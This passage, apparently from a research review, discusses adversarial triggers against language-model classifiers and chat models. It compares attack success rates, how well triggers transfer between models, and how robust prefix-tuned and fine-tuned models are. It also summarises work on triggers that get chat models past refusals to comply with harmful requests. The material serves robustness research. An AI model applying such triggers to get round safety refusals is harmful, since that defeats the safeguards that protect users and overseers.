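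The scoring also makes the attack easier than it would be against a classifier head. Xu and Wang counted an answer as correct if the right label appeared among the first five generated tokens, so a trigger could succeed by making Llama 2 write something irrelevant. A classifier head always picks one of the classes, so a trigger would have to make it pick a wrong one.

They ran a similar test on GPT-3.5 without any fine-tuning. The table gives their results for five-token triggers, in percent.

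| | AG News | SST-2 | Hate speech | IMDB | Fake news | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 68.1 | 92.5 | 68.6 | 86.8 | 54.9 | 58.0 |
| Attack success rate | 62.1 | 23.8 | 39.9 | 51.0 | 64.2 | 39.9 |

These numbers are hard to interpret without results for random strings, which Xu and Wang do not report for GPT-3.5. On fake news and fake reviews, the model was barely better than chance before the attack, and a model that is guessing will change many of its answers after almost any change to the input. It is also unclear whether the search caused the 23.8% on SST-2. In the AToP experiments on RoBERTa, random strings flipped 33% of correct answers on that task, though with three tries per text. Neither the Llama 2 test nor the GPT-3.5 test includes a classifier head.

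### Transfer between models

Triggers that work on one chat model often fail on another. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, searched for triggers that make chat models comply with harmful requests, then tested them on 13 open models. Transfer was inconsistent even within a model family. Triggers found on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa.

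This does not contradict the Llama 2 results of Xu and Wang. A trigger has to produce a particular kind of answer to get past a refusal, but any wrong answer is enough to fool a classifier. Llama 2's two chat models were also pretrained separately, so a failure to transfer between them is not evidence for or against inheritance from a shared backbone.

Meade and colleagues found that models trained to refuse by imitating example answers were much easier to attack than models trained on human or AI preferences between answers. Yet some of the models trained by imitation refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models. The study did not test models with classifier heads.

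Two studies from 2025 address more directly whether fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from the models they are built on. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker much like AToP's. Adversarial inputs found on a public model worked better against versions fine-tuned from it than inputs found on unrelated models did. Fine-tuned generative models therefore inherit some weaknesses.

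However, *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that adversarial images found using a base vision-language model, which takes both images and text, often stop working after full fine-tuning. An attack designed to account for fine-tuning's changes to the model transferred better. How much vulnerability a fine-tuned model appears to inherit therefore depends partly on the attack.

Both studies attack models that generate text, and neither includes a classifier head.

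### Frozen backbones and extra fine-tuning

If fine-tuning damages robust features, a classifier that leaves the backbone unchanged should resist attacks well. Yang and Liu (2022) tested this in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* by comparing prefix-tuning with fine-tuning of all the weights, using GPT-2-medium on SST-2. Prefix-tuning is a form of soft prompting that adds trained vectors to every layer of the frozen model, here ten per layer. The classifier then predicts a label word. The table gives accuracies in percent for some of their attacks. PWWS is another word-substitution attack, and the universal triggers come from Wallace and colleagues' method.

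| Training | Clean | PWWS | TextBugger | Universal triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 93.7 | 24.8 | 17.7 | 23.9 |
| Prefix only | 92.5 | 16.6 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| All weights, adversarial training | 93.6 | 48.4 | 44.6 | 14.2 |
| Prefix only, adversarial training | 93.7 | 30.5 | 27.5 | 9.0 |
| Prefix only, with their defence | 92.6 | 50.4 | 46.7 | 85.7 |

The frozen model was less robust than the fully fine-tuned one under all three attacks, so preserving the pretrained weights is not enough for robustness. The difficulty of training so few parameters may explain part of this weakness. The prefix needed 100 passes through the data, while full fine-tuning needed 9.

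When all weights were trained, adversarial training nearly doubled accuracy under PWWS, a word-substitution attack, but lowered accuracy under universal triggers from 23.9% to 14.2%. Yang and Liu suggest that the altered examples in adversarial training resemble edits within a sentence more than they resemble triggers. A change in training can therefore have opposite effects on robustness to the two attacks, even without a switch from a classifier head to a prompt.

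Their own defence trains an extra prefix while the classifier is in use, adjusting it for each batch of texts so that the model's internal vectors look more like those from correctly classified training examples. This raised accuracy under trigger attacks from 5.1% to 85.7%. The experiment shows that a frozen backbone can support a robust classifier, but it does not compare label words with a classifier head.

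More fine-tuning can also weaken a classifier. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned ten models, including BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Gemma 2B, to detect three kinds of biased text. They either trained a model on 600 examples of the target task or first trained it on 12,000 examples of a related one. Averaged over TextFooler and a second word-substitution attack, the extra stage raised the attack success rate in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and task. For the smallest GPT-2 on gender bias, the rate rose from 39.7% to 47.8%, although clean accuracy improved from 76.3% to 79.1%. (Their text gives this result for hate speech, but their table shows it for gender bias.)

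The extra stage probably moves a model further from its pretrained state, so the result fits the idea that such movement reduces robustness. The three largest models fit this idea less well. Turbal and colleagues trained them with LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen, yet without the extra stage, attacks succeeded against them about 52% of the time, compared with 44% for the seven fully fine-tuned models. LoRA may not be the cause, because the two groups also differ in size and pretraining. The study compares one stage of fine-tuning with two, so it does not test classifier heads against label words.
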